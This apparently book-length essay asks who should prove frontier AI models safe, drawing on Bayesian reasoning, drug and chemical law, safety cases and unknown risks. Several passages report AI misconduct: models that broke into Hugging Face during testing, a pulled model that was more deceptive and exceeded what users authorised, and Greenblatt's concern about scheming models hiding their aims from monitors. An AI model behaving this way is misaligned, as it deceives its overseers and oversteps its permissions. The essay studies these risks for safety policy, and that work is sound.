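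Logic textbooks call this kind of inference an argument from ignorance and usually treat it as a mistake. It would be silly to believe in ghosts because nobody has disproved them. But Hahn and Oaksford point out that some arguments of this form are good. If many careful trials of a drug find no toxic effects, we have a decent reason to think the drug isn't toxic. The difference is that the trials would probably have found toxic effects if there were any.

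Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden danger. She runs a search that would find such a danger 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1.1%. If the search would find such a danger only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8.2%. If the search could not have found the danger at all, the chance stays at 10%, however long she spends on it.

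The same clean test results can be good evidence about one danger and almost no evidence about another. A developer that tests thoroughly for help with biological weapons and finds none has learned something about that danger, but much less about a mechanism that none of its tests would trigger. Calculating how much clean results should lower the estimated risk from a danger nobody has described requires knowing how often the tests would catch one, and nobody knows that.

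### When to hold a model back

Even a good estimate of the danger doesn't tell a developer what to do, because that also depends on what each mistake would cost. A simple rule is to withhold the model if

p × L > D

where p is the probability of harm, L is the size of the harm and D is the cost of delay. Suppose a delay costs 1 unit and the harm would cost 500. Releasing the model then costs 500 × p on average and withholding it costs 1, so withholding pays whenever p is above 1/500, or 0.2%. A developer could be 99% sure that its model was harmless and still be wrong to release it.

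The rule assumes that delay prevents the harm. If six months of extra work would reduce p only from 1% to 0.9%, the delay would avoid an expected loss of 0.5 (0.1% of 500) but cause a loss of 1. Anyone who calls for a delay therefore has to explain what will happen during it.

In the table, we combine the rule with the effect of a clean search, assuming that any hidden danger will cause the harm.

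| Chance of danger before the search | After a clean search that finds 20% of dangers | After one that finds 90% | After one that finds 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0.80% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

With the cut-off at 0.2%, someone who starts at 10% should release the model only after the best of these searches. Someone who starts at 1% can release it after a search that finds 90% of dangers, and someone who starts at 0.1% doesn't need a search at all. In the comments on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano suggested that safety standards don't have to classify every system correctly, as long as they return "unsafe" in more than 90% of unsafe cases. The person he was debating thought 90% was too low. On these figures, each could be right, depending on how worried they were before the testing.

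If everyone agrees on p, nobody needs a burden of proof. The developer should withhold the model if the agreed figure is 5% and release it if it is 0.01%. The burden matters when people disagree about p and no available test can settle it. Suppose pessimists put p at 2% and optimists put it at 0.01%. Withholding the model means a loss of 1 whoever is right. Releasing it means an expected loss of 10 if the pessimists are right and 0.05 if the optimists are. Anyone who gives the pessimists more than about a 9.5% chance of being right should therefore want the model withheld, even if they think the optimists have the better argument.

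This is the best defence of the critic's position, and it depends entirely on the size of the harm. If the harm were 20 units instead of 500, even the pessimists should release the model, since a 2% chance of it gives an expected harm of only 0.4. If the harm were a million units, the cut-off would be one in a million, and no known test could show that a model's risk was below that. People who disagree about unknown dangers usually disagree about the size of the harm (L) as well as its probability (p).

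Another reason to put the burden on developers doesn't depend on the size of the harm. The developer built the model, holds its training records and can run tests that outsiders can't. It also profits from the release. If outsiders had to prove danger, the developer would have an incentive not to look for it. In a debate about pausing AI, one commenter objected to giving the people best placed to demonstrate safety "a free pass" to demand that others prove them wrong.

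### How the law has divided the burden for drugs and chemicals

Since 1938, American law has required drug makers to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling without the FDA's approval if the agency raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days.

In September 1960, the FDA gave one of these applications to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had joined the agency the month before. The drug was thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. Kelsey and her colleagues thought the evidence was thin. The company had not properly shown how the body absorbed the drug, and some of its clinical reports read more like testimonials than studies. She judged the application incomplete, so the company had to resubmit it and the 60 days started over. This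 happened several times, while the company complained to her superiors.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide for months. She asked the company about it and also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Late that year, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug had harmed thousands of children around the world. The company withdrew its American application in March 1962.

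Kelsey was able to hold the drug back before she discovered its main danger because she only had to find that the company had not shown it was safe. The critic wanted a burden of proof to work this way, and the case shows that such a rule can protect people from a harm nobody has yet identified.

The details of the thalidomide case are less reassuring. Companies did not routinely test drugs for harm to the fetus in 1960, so a more careful application might have satisfied the FDA without revealing the danger. The rule worked partly because the company's evidence was poor overall. Kelsey also asked about a particular danger, harm during pregnancy, though she had no proof of it. And because the law regulated sales but largely not trials, the company had already given the drug to many American doctors to try on their patients, and some American children were harmed as a result. AI developers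 left a similar gap when they focused their assessments on public release and paid less attention to training and internal use.

Since Congress tightened the law in 1962, a company has needed the FDA's explicit approval and has had to show that its drug is effective as well as safe.

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 and follows the principle "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply information about its hazards. Registration does not mean the substance has been approved, but to restrict it, the authorities generally have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk. For certain very hazardous substances, the burden of proof returns to companies, which must apply for permission to use them.

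The United States handled chemicals differently until 2016. Its 1976 law allowed tens of thousands of existing chemicals to stay on the market without new tests. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order a company to test a chemical, it usually had to show that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, which was hard without test results. In 1989 the agency had strong evidence against asbestos and banned most uses of it, but two years later a federal court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. In 2016 Congress made it easier to order tests and required the EPA to reach a finding on each new chemical before it goes on sale.

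The old chemicals law put the burden of proof on critics. Nobody had to look for dangers, so a product could stay on the market for lack of evidence against it. Drug law and REACH put the burden on companies, but they require specified kinds of evidence, not proof that a product has no unknown dangers. A company that supplies this evidence has met its burden even if the evidence misses something.

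### Safety cases

There is no agreed list of studies that would show a frontier model to be safe, so AI researchers have looked to industries where the developer makes its own argument for safety, called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents in the 1960s to 1980s. Safety rules in industries such as energy and petrochemicals had specified how companies should design their equipment, and critics complained that a company could follow every rule without considering whether the whole plant was safe.

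A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer must argue otherwise. It must state what would count as safe enough, give the arguments and evidence, and specify the conditions under which they hold. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model, in which the developer aims to show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The developer argues that the model lacks the abilities it would need to do this. The case also allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, and the developer must write a new one once that allowance runs out. This partly addresses the risk that a model becomes dangerous after release because people learn to get more out of it.

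A developer could make other arguments about a stronger model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments that a model is safe. The first is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the controls around it are strong enough to stop it if it is able. The third is that the developer has grounds to trust the model not to try, even if the controls might fail. The fourth is for much more powerful systems, where the developer might have to rely on the judgement of other AI systems that it has reason to trust. Each argument needs stronger evidence than the one before, and only the evidence for the first resembles the tests of ability that developers know best.

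A safety case must show that a developer followed its own policy and explain why following it makes the model safe. This exposes the problem of unknown dangers, because any argument that "we checked every way this could go wrong" includes the claim that the list is complete. Anthropic made this claim explicitly in August 2026 when it wrote that its threat modeling was sufficient. Putting the claim in writing makes it easier for reviewers to challenge.

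A written safety claim can still be false. Christiano had praised Anthropic's first policy for requiring an affirmative case for the safety of its most dangerous future models, which would take new science. His critic expected developers to say that they had built the best available tools, solved every known problem and did not expect any others. Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when one caught fire in the air in 2006, killing everyone on board. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can create false confidence and that there is little empirical evidence on how well they work, although most practitioners think they do. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), whose background is in safety assurance and law, still call the debate about safety cases for frontier models "nascent".

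### Can anyone meet the burden?

A common complaint is that nobody can prove a model has no unknown problems, so a developer required to prove it could never release anything. One commenter thought that requiring proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt amounted to banning AI development, because nobody knew what such a proof would look like.

This is a good objection to demanding proof, and it applies to the critics when they ask for strong evidence that there are no other catastrophic problems. But who has to provide the evidence is a separate question from how strong it must be. The FDA does not ask for proof that a drug has no undiscovered side effects. In its sketches of possible safety cases, Anthropic concedes that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It aims instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability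 of catastrophe. A full safety case might run to hundreds of pages.

The same objection applies to calculating that limit. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails by testing thousands of valves, but a developer has no comparable way to count the kinds of failure it hasn't thought of. Its limit would therefore depend heavily on judgement. A developer could meet a lighter burden of proof, but lightening the burden would also weaken our protection from the dangers that led the critics to demand it.

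Another difficulty is that a developer may have to build the model to get the evidence. One defender of safety policies agreed that it was safer, and probably right, to put the burden of proof on those who want to build larger models, but hesitated because getting evidence of safety might require building models that the rule would forbid without that evidence.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. When staff began to use it, they saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from what it had learned, and then restored limited use. If the company had needed complete evidence before anyone used the model, it could not have learned which tests were missing.

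In medicine, the burden of proof rises in steps. A company needs some evidence to give a drug to a few volunteers, more to give it to hundreds of patients, and still more to sell it. AI developers can do the same. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to study its models' behaviour and test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers.

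Building in steps answers the objection only if each step is safe enough to take. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so gathering the evidence caused harm. Evidence from a small model may also be a poor guide to a large one if some problems appear only in the large one, as the critics' argument assumes. Demanding evidence before building is therefore reasonable if the demand is proportionate to the next step, but much less reasonable if it covers everything the technology might one day do.

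The most important objection is that delay also harms people. A model that speeds up medical research could save people who will die if it arrives a year late. In the debate about a pause, one participant warned that applying the same burden of proof to every earlier technology would have stifled a huge amount of innovation.

Drug regulation has had a similar dispute. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law passed after thalidomide had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and cost patients more than it saved them. Other economists have challenged his estimates, but he identified a real bias. When a regulator approves a bad drug, everyone can see the victims and knows whom to blame, but when it delays a good one, the patients who die usually never learn that the drug could have saved them. Even thalidomide turned out to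 have benefits, and in 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy.

The p × L rule includes these victims in D. If a delay did 50 units of harm instead of 1, and the harm from release were still 500, withholding the model would make sense only if p were above 10%. So the objection is a reason to count the harm from delay honestly, but it doesn't tell us in advance who should carry the burden of proof. Delaying a model that is slightly better than one already on sale by a few weeks probably does the public little harm. The harm may be large if the model could find new treatments, or if the delay would let a careless competitor take the lead.

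Another participant in the debate proposed a sensible way to divide the burden of proof. Critics should have to show that AI as a technology could be dangerous, which this person thought they had already done. The maker of each particular system should then have to show that it is safe. This avoids asking every inventor to disprove every fear. Critics would still have to describe the dangers they have in mind, since a danger nobody can describe is hard to connect to any particular system.

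### Would companies accept it?

Developers may not carry the burden of proof even if they should. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches how to control AI systems that might be working against their developers, argues that companies are unlikely to produce "high-assurance safety cases". These are thorough, auditable arguments showing that the total risk of an existential catastrophe is very low, for example below 0.25% over a company's lifetime. If companies build AI within about four years that outperforms the best human experts at essentially all intellectual work, he gives them less than a 20% chance of successfully making such a case.

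The first obstacle is theft. A company would have to protect its model against the most determined operations of the most capable states, and Greenblatt doubts that any company could do this in time without crippling its work. The second is scheming, in which a model deliberately hides aims that its developers would not accept. He thinks it will be hard to gather enough evidence to rule this out. Even if nearly all the evidence looked good, he could imagine his estimate falling only to about 3%. To get from there to 0.25%, the company would have to justify a further reduction of about twelvefold, for example by proving that its controls would stop a scheming model.

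These numbers are one person's judgement, and Greenblatt says they depend heavily on how likely scheming seemed beforehand. His argument still shows how demanding a low risk limit would be, even for a danger researchers have studied for years. The risk from any unidentified danger would have to fit within the same 0.25%.

Greenblatt also expects companies to carry on without such a case. Producing one might require a pause of many years, which would ruin a company whose rivals kept going. In many of these situations he would not want the most responsible companies to stop, because they could use their models to reduce the risk from others. He is therefore sceptical of tests that could contribute to a safety case if they came out well but would change nothing if they came out badly. A developer running such a test doesn't bear the burden of proof, because it will go ahead whatever the result.

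Events since then fit his view only partly. In 2026 OpenAI paused training, cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and moved on to a successor, as its name for the next model shows. Anthropic delayed a model by weeks. The companies have been willing to accept real setbacks, but so far only for delays far shorter than Greenblatt thinks a high-assurance case would need. The cancelled release is also weak evidence about the burden of proof. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that tests had shown the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed what users had authorised. A company that stops because it has found a problem would do so whoever had the burden of proof. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is better evidence, because the company applied its strictest controls while it was still unsure whether the model had reached the Critical threshold.

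### Where the burden lies in late 2026

The European Union comes closest to making developers argue that their models are safe. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code promise to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, to look for risks beyond a fixed list, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must send their reasoning to the EU's AI Office, but they don't need its approval before release. The code also covers some internal use. OpenAI's framework for meeting these duties includes some internally deployed models where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

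California requires large developers to publish a safety policy, follow it, and summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model. They can be fined for breaking the policy or making false statements about it. But they don't have to convince the state that the model is safe, and a company that honestly reports a weak assessment may have complied. New York's law takes a similar approach.

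The United States has no equivalent national law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. Later that month, six companies promised internal controls and outside auditors in a White House accord that has no legal force. OpenAI presents its agreements with outside evaluators as a way of meeting the accord, and thezvi finds this plausible. An auditor can make it harder for a developer to fool itself, but the accord doesn't give anyone the power to withhold a model because the developer's evidence is too weak.

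OpenAI, a developer, has accepted the burden of proof most directly. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

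*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI's safety process for training runs should work. After the training team writes its case for a run, someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. There must also be a plan to pause all training that relies on the case if a new problem undermines it. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

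A single veto is a strong rule for a dispute about p because the most worried reviewer can stop the run without persuading the others. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI and share its interest in finishing the model. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed requiring every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed levels of ability. The Greek site InfoCom (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

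Christiano was right that nobody could shift the burden of proof by declaring it shifted. OpenAI accepted more of it after its models had broken into another company's systems, and the new rules deal mainly with the problems the incident exposed, such as containment and monitoring. His critic had predicted roughly this. Under the September guidelines, monitoring should reliably catch known types of misbehaviour. An unknown type would be raised only in the dissenting report, and only if its writer thought of it.

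## How to reason about risks nobody has identified

Under OpenAI's guidelines, whoever writes the dissenting report on a training run should estimate the run's risk independently. This reviewer can name some of the dangers, but she must also decide how much risk to add for dangers that neither she nor the training team has thought of, and it isn't obvious how to estimate that.

### Three kinds of ignorance

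Some dangers have a known probability. If a medicine has damaged the liver of about one patient in 10,000 over many years, its maker can predict roughly how many future patients will fall ill, but not which ones.

Other dangers are easy to describe but have no known probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it through the New York subway. There are no records of such attacks from which to calculate how likely one is. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

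The hardest risks to reason about are those nobody has identified. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, it could have imported coal instead. The decision-makers didn't consider what burning coal does to the climate, which now looks like one of the best reasons for their choice. The example comes from *Beyond Uncertainty*, in which the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson call this problem limited awareness. By their definition, people are aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account in the decision at hand without more evidence or further thought. Limited awareness therefore covers forgotten ideas as well as ideas nobody has had. In the invented power grid case, the testers had limited awareness even though an engineer had published a description of the danger.

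More data would improve the estimate for the medicine, and experts can at least argue about the subway attack. Neither helps with a danger missing from the developer's list, however carefully the developer measures the others.

### Giving "something else" a probability

One natural response is to add "something else" to the list of risks and give it a probability. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed a similar entry for lists of explanations, a catch-all hypothesis that is true if every other explanation is false, but he advised against giving it a probability.

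*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) explains the difficulty with a story about a food inspector. She assumes a dish has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive. That result is over three million times more likely in a careless kitchen (0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000) than in a careful one (0.01⁵, or one in ten billion). If she started undecided and these were the only possibilities, she should now be practically certain the kitchen is careless.

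Then she realizes that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every dish test positive. If she had given contamination a 1% chance beforehand, she should now be about 98% sure of it.

Before the inspector thought of contaminated strips, including "something else" in her list of explanations would not have led her to them. To update a hypothesis on evidence, she needs to know how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. "Something else" covers both contaminated strips, which make five positive results certain, and strips that have stopped working, which make them impossible, so it doesn't give those results a definite probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave unspecified both the probability of "something else" and how likely the evidence would be if it were true. The inspector can still say how much more probable a careless kitchen is than a careful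 one, but not how probable either is.

In an exchange published in 1962 and reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2014), the statistician Dennis Lindley said he might assign a probability of ε, which mathematicians use for a very small number, to all the hypotheses he hadn't listed. George Barnard, also a statistician, replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and that "Choice of letter has an emotional significance." The same objection applies to a developer that calls the remaining risk "negligible".

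Researchers still handle the problem in different ways. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines the judgements of several theories of consciousness, considers reserving some probability for an unknown theory, but the team could not say how much to reserve or what such a theory would predict. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024), on a proposed theory in particle physics, uses numbers to compare imaginary physicists who differ only in how probable they consider alternative explanations, including ones nobody has conceived. The comparison makes clear what they disagree about, but not which of them is right.

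Evidence can still support "something else" when every listed explanation fits it badly. Five positive results were unlikely even in a careless kitchen, so the inspector looked for another explanation. Similarly, when a model does something unlikely under all of a developer's threat models, the developer has learned that its list is incomplete. An expected test result reveals much less about what the list is missing.

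The history of science is another reason to take the catch-all seriously. Scientists often accept a theory after ruling out its rivals, which works only if the truth is among the theories they considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford used cases such as nineteenth-century theories of heredity to argue that good scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. He called these unconceived alternatives.

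A developer that argues for safety by ruling out one threat after another reasons the same way and runs the same risk. But Stanford's cases concern deep theories about things nobody could observe directly. Listing the ways a model can do harm might be easier, because developers can watch it work, or harder, because some users will look for ways nobody has listed. His argument is a good reason to give "something else" a probability above zero, but it doesn't provide a figure.

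### Expecting the list to grow

Steele and Stefánsson start from the puzzle that people can often predict that they will become aware of some new possibility, but can't predict which one, since that would mean being aware of it already.

In one of their examples, a conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can keep pulling it up by hand or release a moth that may eat it. She considers two possibilities, that the moth eats the cactus and that it doesn't. It hasn't occurred to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Australia released such a moth in the 1920s, and the moth eradicated the cactus, but some other species that Australians introduced to control pests caused serious trouble.

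Suppose the conservationist knows that earlier introductions surprised people. She can't list the next surprise, but she can see that she could easily stop pulling up cactus, while a moth that has spread would be very hard to remove. If she expects to learn about new possibilities, the option that lets her change her mind is worth more than her list suggests. Steele and Stefánsson argue more generally that expecting one's awareness to grow changes what it is reasonable to do in fairly predictable ways, and that standard decision theory can account for this without radical change.

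The same reasoning favours offering a model to a few customers from the developer's own computers over publishing its weights. But keeping options open is useful only if the developer will learn something in the meantime.

The conservationist also needs some idea of how bad a surprise might be. Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events*, suggested valuing unforeseen events by their similarity to foreseen ones. This works when a new mechanism leads to a familiar kind of harm. In the invented hospital case, nobody foresaw that an AI agent would read maintenance notes as commands, but the developer could have estimated how much harm a break-in at a hospital would do. The method doesn't work for a harm unlike any we know, because there is nothing to compare it with.

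### When the assessment may be wrong

We can also avoid asking about unlisted dangers directly and ask how far to trust the assessment that left them out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the chance of a catastrophe, their figure holds only if their argument is sound. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | assessment sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | assessment flawed) × P(flawed)

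where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a developer puts the risk of harm from a model at one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the assessment has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of harm if it does. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in ten thousand. That is about a hundred times the developer's figure, and about 99% of it comes from the possible flaw. Refining the same assessment until the developer's figure fell to one in a billion would barely change the total, while halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it.

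Most flawed assessments could overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but when the estimate is one in a million, the true risk can be much higher and almost no lower. Correcting for a possible flaw matters much less for moderate risks. If the developer had estimated 10%, the same possible flaw would hardly affect the total.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test shows that capable people who know the stakes can still miss a serious risk. On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their model had left out reactions involving lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, and these reactions greatly increased the yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

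The failure was unanticipated in the sense that the designers had ruled out its mechanism. They knew that the bomb contained lithium-7 but wrongly assumed that it would not matter. But everyone knew that a hydrogen bomb was dangerous, and a much larger exclusion zone would have protected people without anyone having to understand lithium-7.

Lord Kelvin made a mistake that would have been harder to avoid. In the nineteenth century he calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which was then undiscovered. Ord and colleagues call Kelvin's mistake a failure of theory and Castle Bravo a failure of the model, and they treat calculation errors as a separate problem. A reviewer can catch a calculation error by redoing the sums, but a reviewer who redid Kelvin's would have got the same answer.

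#### Where the two percentages come from

The formula doesn't give the probability of a flaw. For a rough idea, Ord and colleagues look at how often experts make mistakes. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal came under as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample from two top journals, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. So a 1% chance of a flaw is not outlandish. But safety assessments differ from biomedical papers, and most copying errors wouldn't change whether a model is judged safe.

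There is even less evidence about the chance of harm if the assessment is flawed. The table gives the total risk for several guesses at that chance and at the chance of a flaw, when the assessment's estimate of the risk is one in a million.

| Chance of a serious flaw | If a flaw brings a 10% chance of harm | If it brings a 1% chance | If it brings a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
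| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The largest total is 5,000 times the smallest, and many of the figures in between are defensible. The method is therefore better for showing that an estimate of one in a million is too confident than for choosing a replacement.

A case from physics suggests that a flaw in a risk assessment can have very little chance of leading to harm. In 1999 physicists studied whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. They put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the stars we can see. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. Even if such disasters were common, anyone considering the question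 would be on a planet that had survived, so our survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues use the particle-collision case to show that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument. That's fair, but finding the flaw didn't reveal a greater danger. The same may be true of many flawed assessments of AI models. One reason to expect worse from AI is that, unlike with particle collisions, other people and possibly the model itself may be searching for what the assessors missed.

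The formula is most useful for checking very small probability estimates. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a later accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, would cause a black-hole disaster. An error in the physics is far more likely than that. The imaginary safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched for an AI model has a similar problem, because its target is a chance of catastrophe below one in ten million per year. If a flaw in the case brought a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, the chance of such a flaw would have to be below one in 100,000 to meet that target, and few people would claim such a low chance of error for any argument about a new technology.

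### Should developers publish a number?

In 2023, Joe Collman asked for strong evidence that models posed no other catastrophic problems. In April 2025, he, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the policies of five developers in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They compared the developers' task to crossing a minefield. A developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones it can't detect yet. They found that the policies dealt best with the risks developers could already detect and largely neglected the ones they couldn't.

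Collman and colleagues want each developer to publish an estimate of the total risk it is creating, including from dangers nobody has identified. They also want it to state how reliable its safeguards are, how much remaining risk it will accept, and how it arrived at each number. They would accept a guess, as long as the developer updates it. They believe that frontier research is very likely to end in an extinction-level disaster and expect that honest figures would make continued development look reckless, but someone much less worried could ask for the same estimates.

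An example from Collman and colleagues shows why a list of dangers is not enough. In the policy they reviewed, Anthropic promised a compelling case that none of the dangers it left untested posed a substantial risk. But it left highly persuasive AI out of the policy because it did not yet understand that danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a developer could leave persuasion out after showing that the risk was low, but not because it didn't understand the risk. Anthropic has since partly met this demand by estimating the overall danger from its models in its Risk Reports.

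The December 2025 rating of twelve policies by Stelling and colleagues supports part of the complaint. Every company scored between 0% and 10% for committing to a process for finding new kinds of risk before release, where 10% means that the policy barely acknowledges the subject. Amazon and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia mentioned testing for "emerging risks", but none described a search designed to find them. No company published scores for the likelihood or severity of the dangers it listed.

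The companies did slightly better on looking for new kinds of risk after release. Meta and Cohere scored 50%, while nine of the twelve scored 10% or less. Meta also scored 75% for its plans to add new dangers to its assessments, but the process starts only when a model can carry out an entire threat scenario. That could be too late for a danger that builds up gradually. The study covers Anthropic's previous policy, so these scores don't describe every company's current rules.

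A company could improve its score by promising to search for unidentified risks, but nobody could tell from that promise how much risk the search had missed. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to look continually for unknown categories of risk "as they emerge". Collman and colleagues welcomed the promise but objected that a developer also needs protection against dangers nobody has identified yet.

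#### Whether such a number would mean anything

Carpenter and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that developers can do what Collman wants. Analysts usually calculate probabilities by dividing everything that could happen into separate outcomes and distributing the probability among them. If nobody can list the outcomes, they argue, probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning". They think this is true of frontier AI, because people have yet to imagine many of the possible harms.

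One proposal for estimating these risks borrows from American terrorism insurance, where the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One such exercise described a car bomb in Atlanta that scatters radioactive caesium, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. For AI, one group would write equally detailed stories of catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance specialists would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Repeating this would give at least a rough probability to dangers nobody had imagined before. It could also calm people, since some frightening stories look much less likely once somebody has to spell out every step.

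This is a good way to lengthen the list, but it doesn't show how much is still missing, because a hundred new stories might cover most of the remaining danger or hardly any of it.

A weaker form of Collman's demand still holds despite this objection, because a developer that releases a model is already acting on some view of the unlisted risk. In the earlier example, a delay meant a loss of 1 unit and the harm a loss of 500, so release made sense only if the total risk was below 0.2%. If the listed dangers add up to 0.15%, anyone who approves the release is acting as if the unlisted ones add less than 0.05%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more generally that when doing nothing is itself a choice, people assessing risks have to work with rough and disputed probabilities because they have nothing better.

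The developer could publish that 0.05% as the level the unlisted risk must be below, and explain why it believes the risk is that low. Outsiders could then argue with the reasons. This would be more honest than announcing that the unlisted risk is 0.03%, which would look like a measurement even though nobody has measured the risk.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Any technology might have dangers nobody has thought of, so that possibility alone can't help anyone decide which models to release. If it were enough to stop a release, it would also have stopped vaccines, bicycles and the previous version of the same model.

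Ord and colleagues answer a version of this objection about dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will somehow destroy the world, or that holding on to it will. There is no more reason to fear one than the other, so the two possibilities cancel out. On this view, unknown dangers count against an option only if there is some reason to expect more of them from it than from the alternative.

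Critics of AI have to supply such a reason, and they can't just point to how bad the harm might be. Philosophers call that move Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies to this objection that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer works for people who accept those estimates, but the estimates draw heavily on dangers researchers have already named, so they give little support to an extra allowance for dangers nobody has named.

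Critics do have better reasons to worry about unlisted dangers than the size of the harm. A frontier model can write and run code, people use it for tasks its makers never considered, and each new model can do things the last one couldn't. Most products, such as pencils and bicycles, have few or none of these properties, so unlisted dangers are more likely from a new frontier model. The same properties also make unlisted benefits more likely; a model might, for example, find a treatment nobody was looking for.

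Unlisted harms are a strong reason to delay a release only if they can't be undone, so critics have to argue that some of them can't be. Many would be temporary, such as a week of late parcels. The case for waiting is stronger when the harm is permanent, because a treatment that arrives a year late can still help everyone who falls ill after that, whereas a catastrophe may leave nobody to help. But delay can also cause permanent losses, since people who die during that year never benefit from the treatment.

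Unknown safeguards weaken the case further. Suppose a model gives a criminal correct instructions for making a poison, but the plan fails because a supplier notices that the order looks odd. The developer didn't know about the supplier's checks, so its assessment didn't count on them. The world probably contains many such obstacles, and they reduce the chance that a missed danger will lead to harm, which is P(harm | assessment flawed) in the formula. But a capable model may also help people get around these obstacles, so safeguards that worked in the past may stop working.

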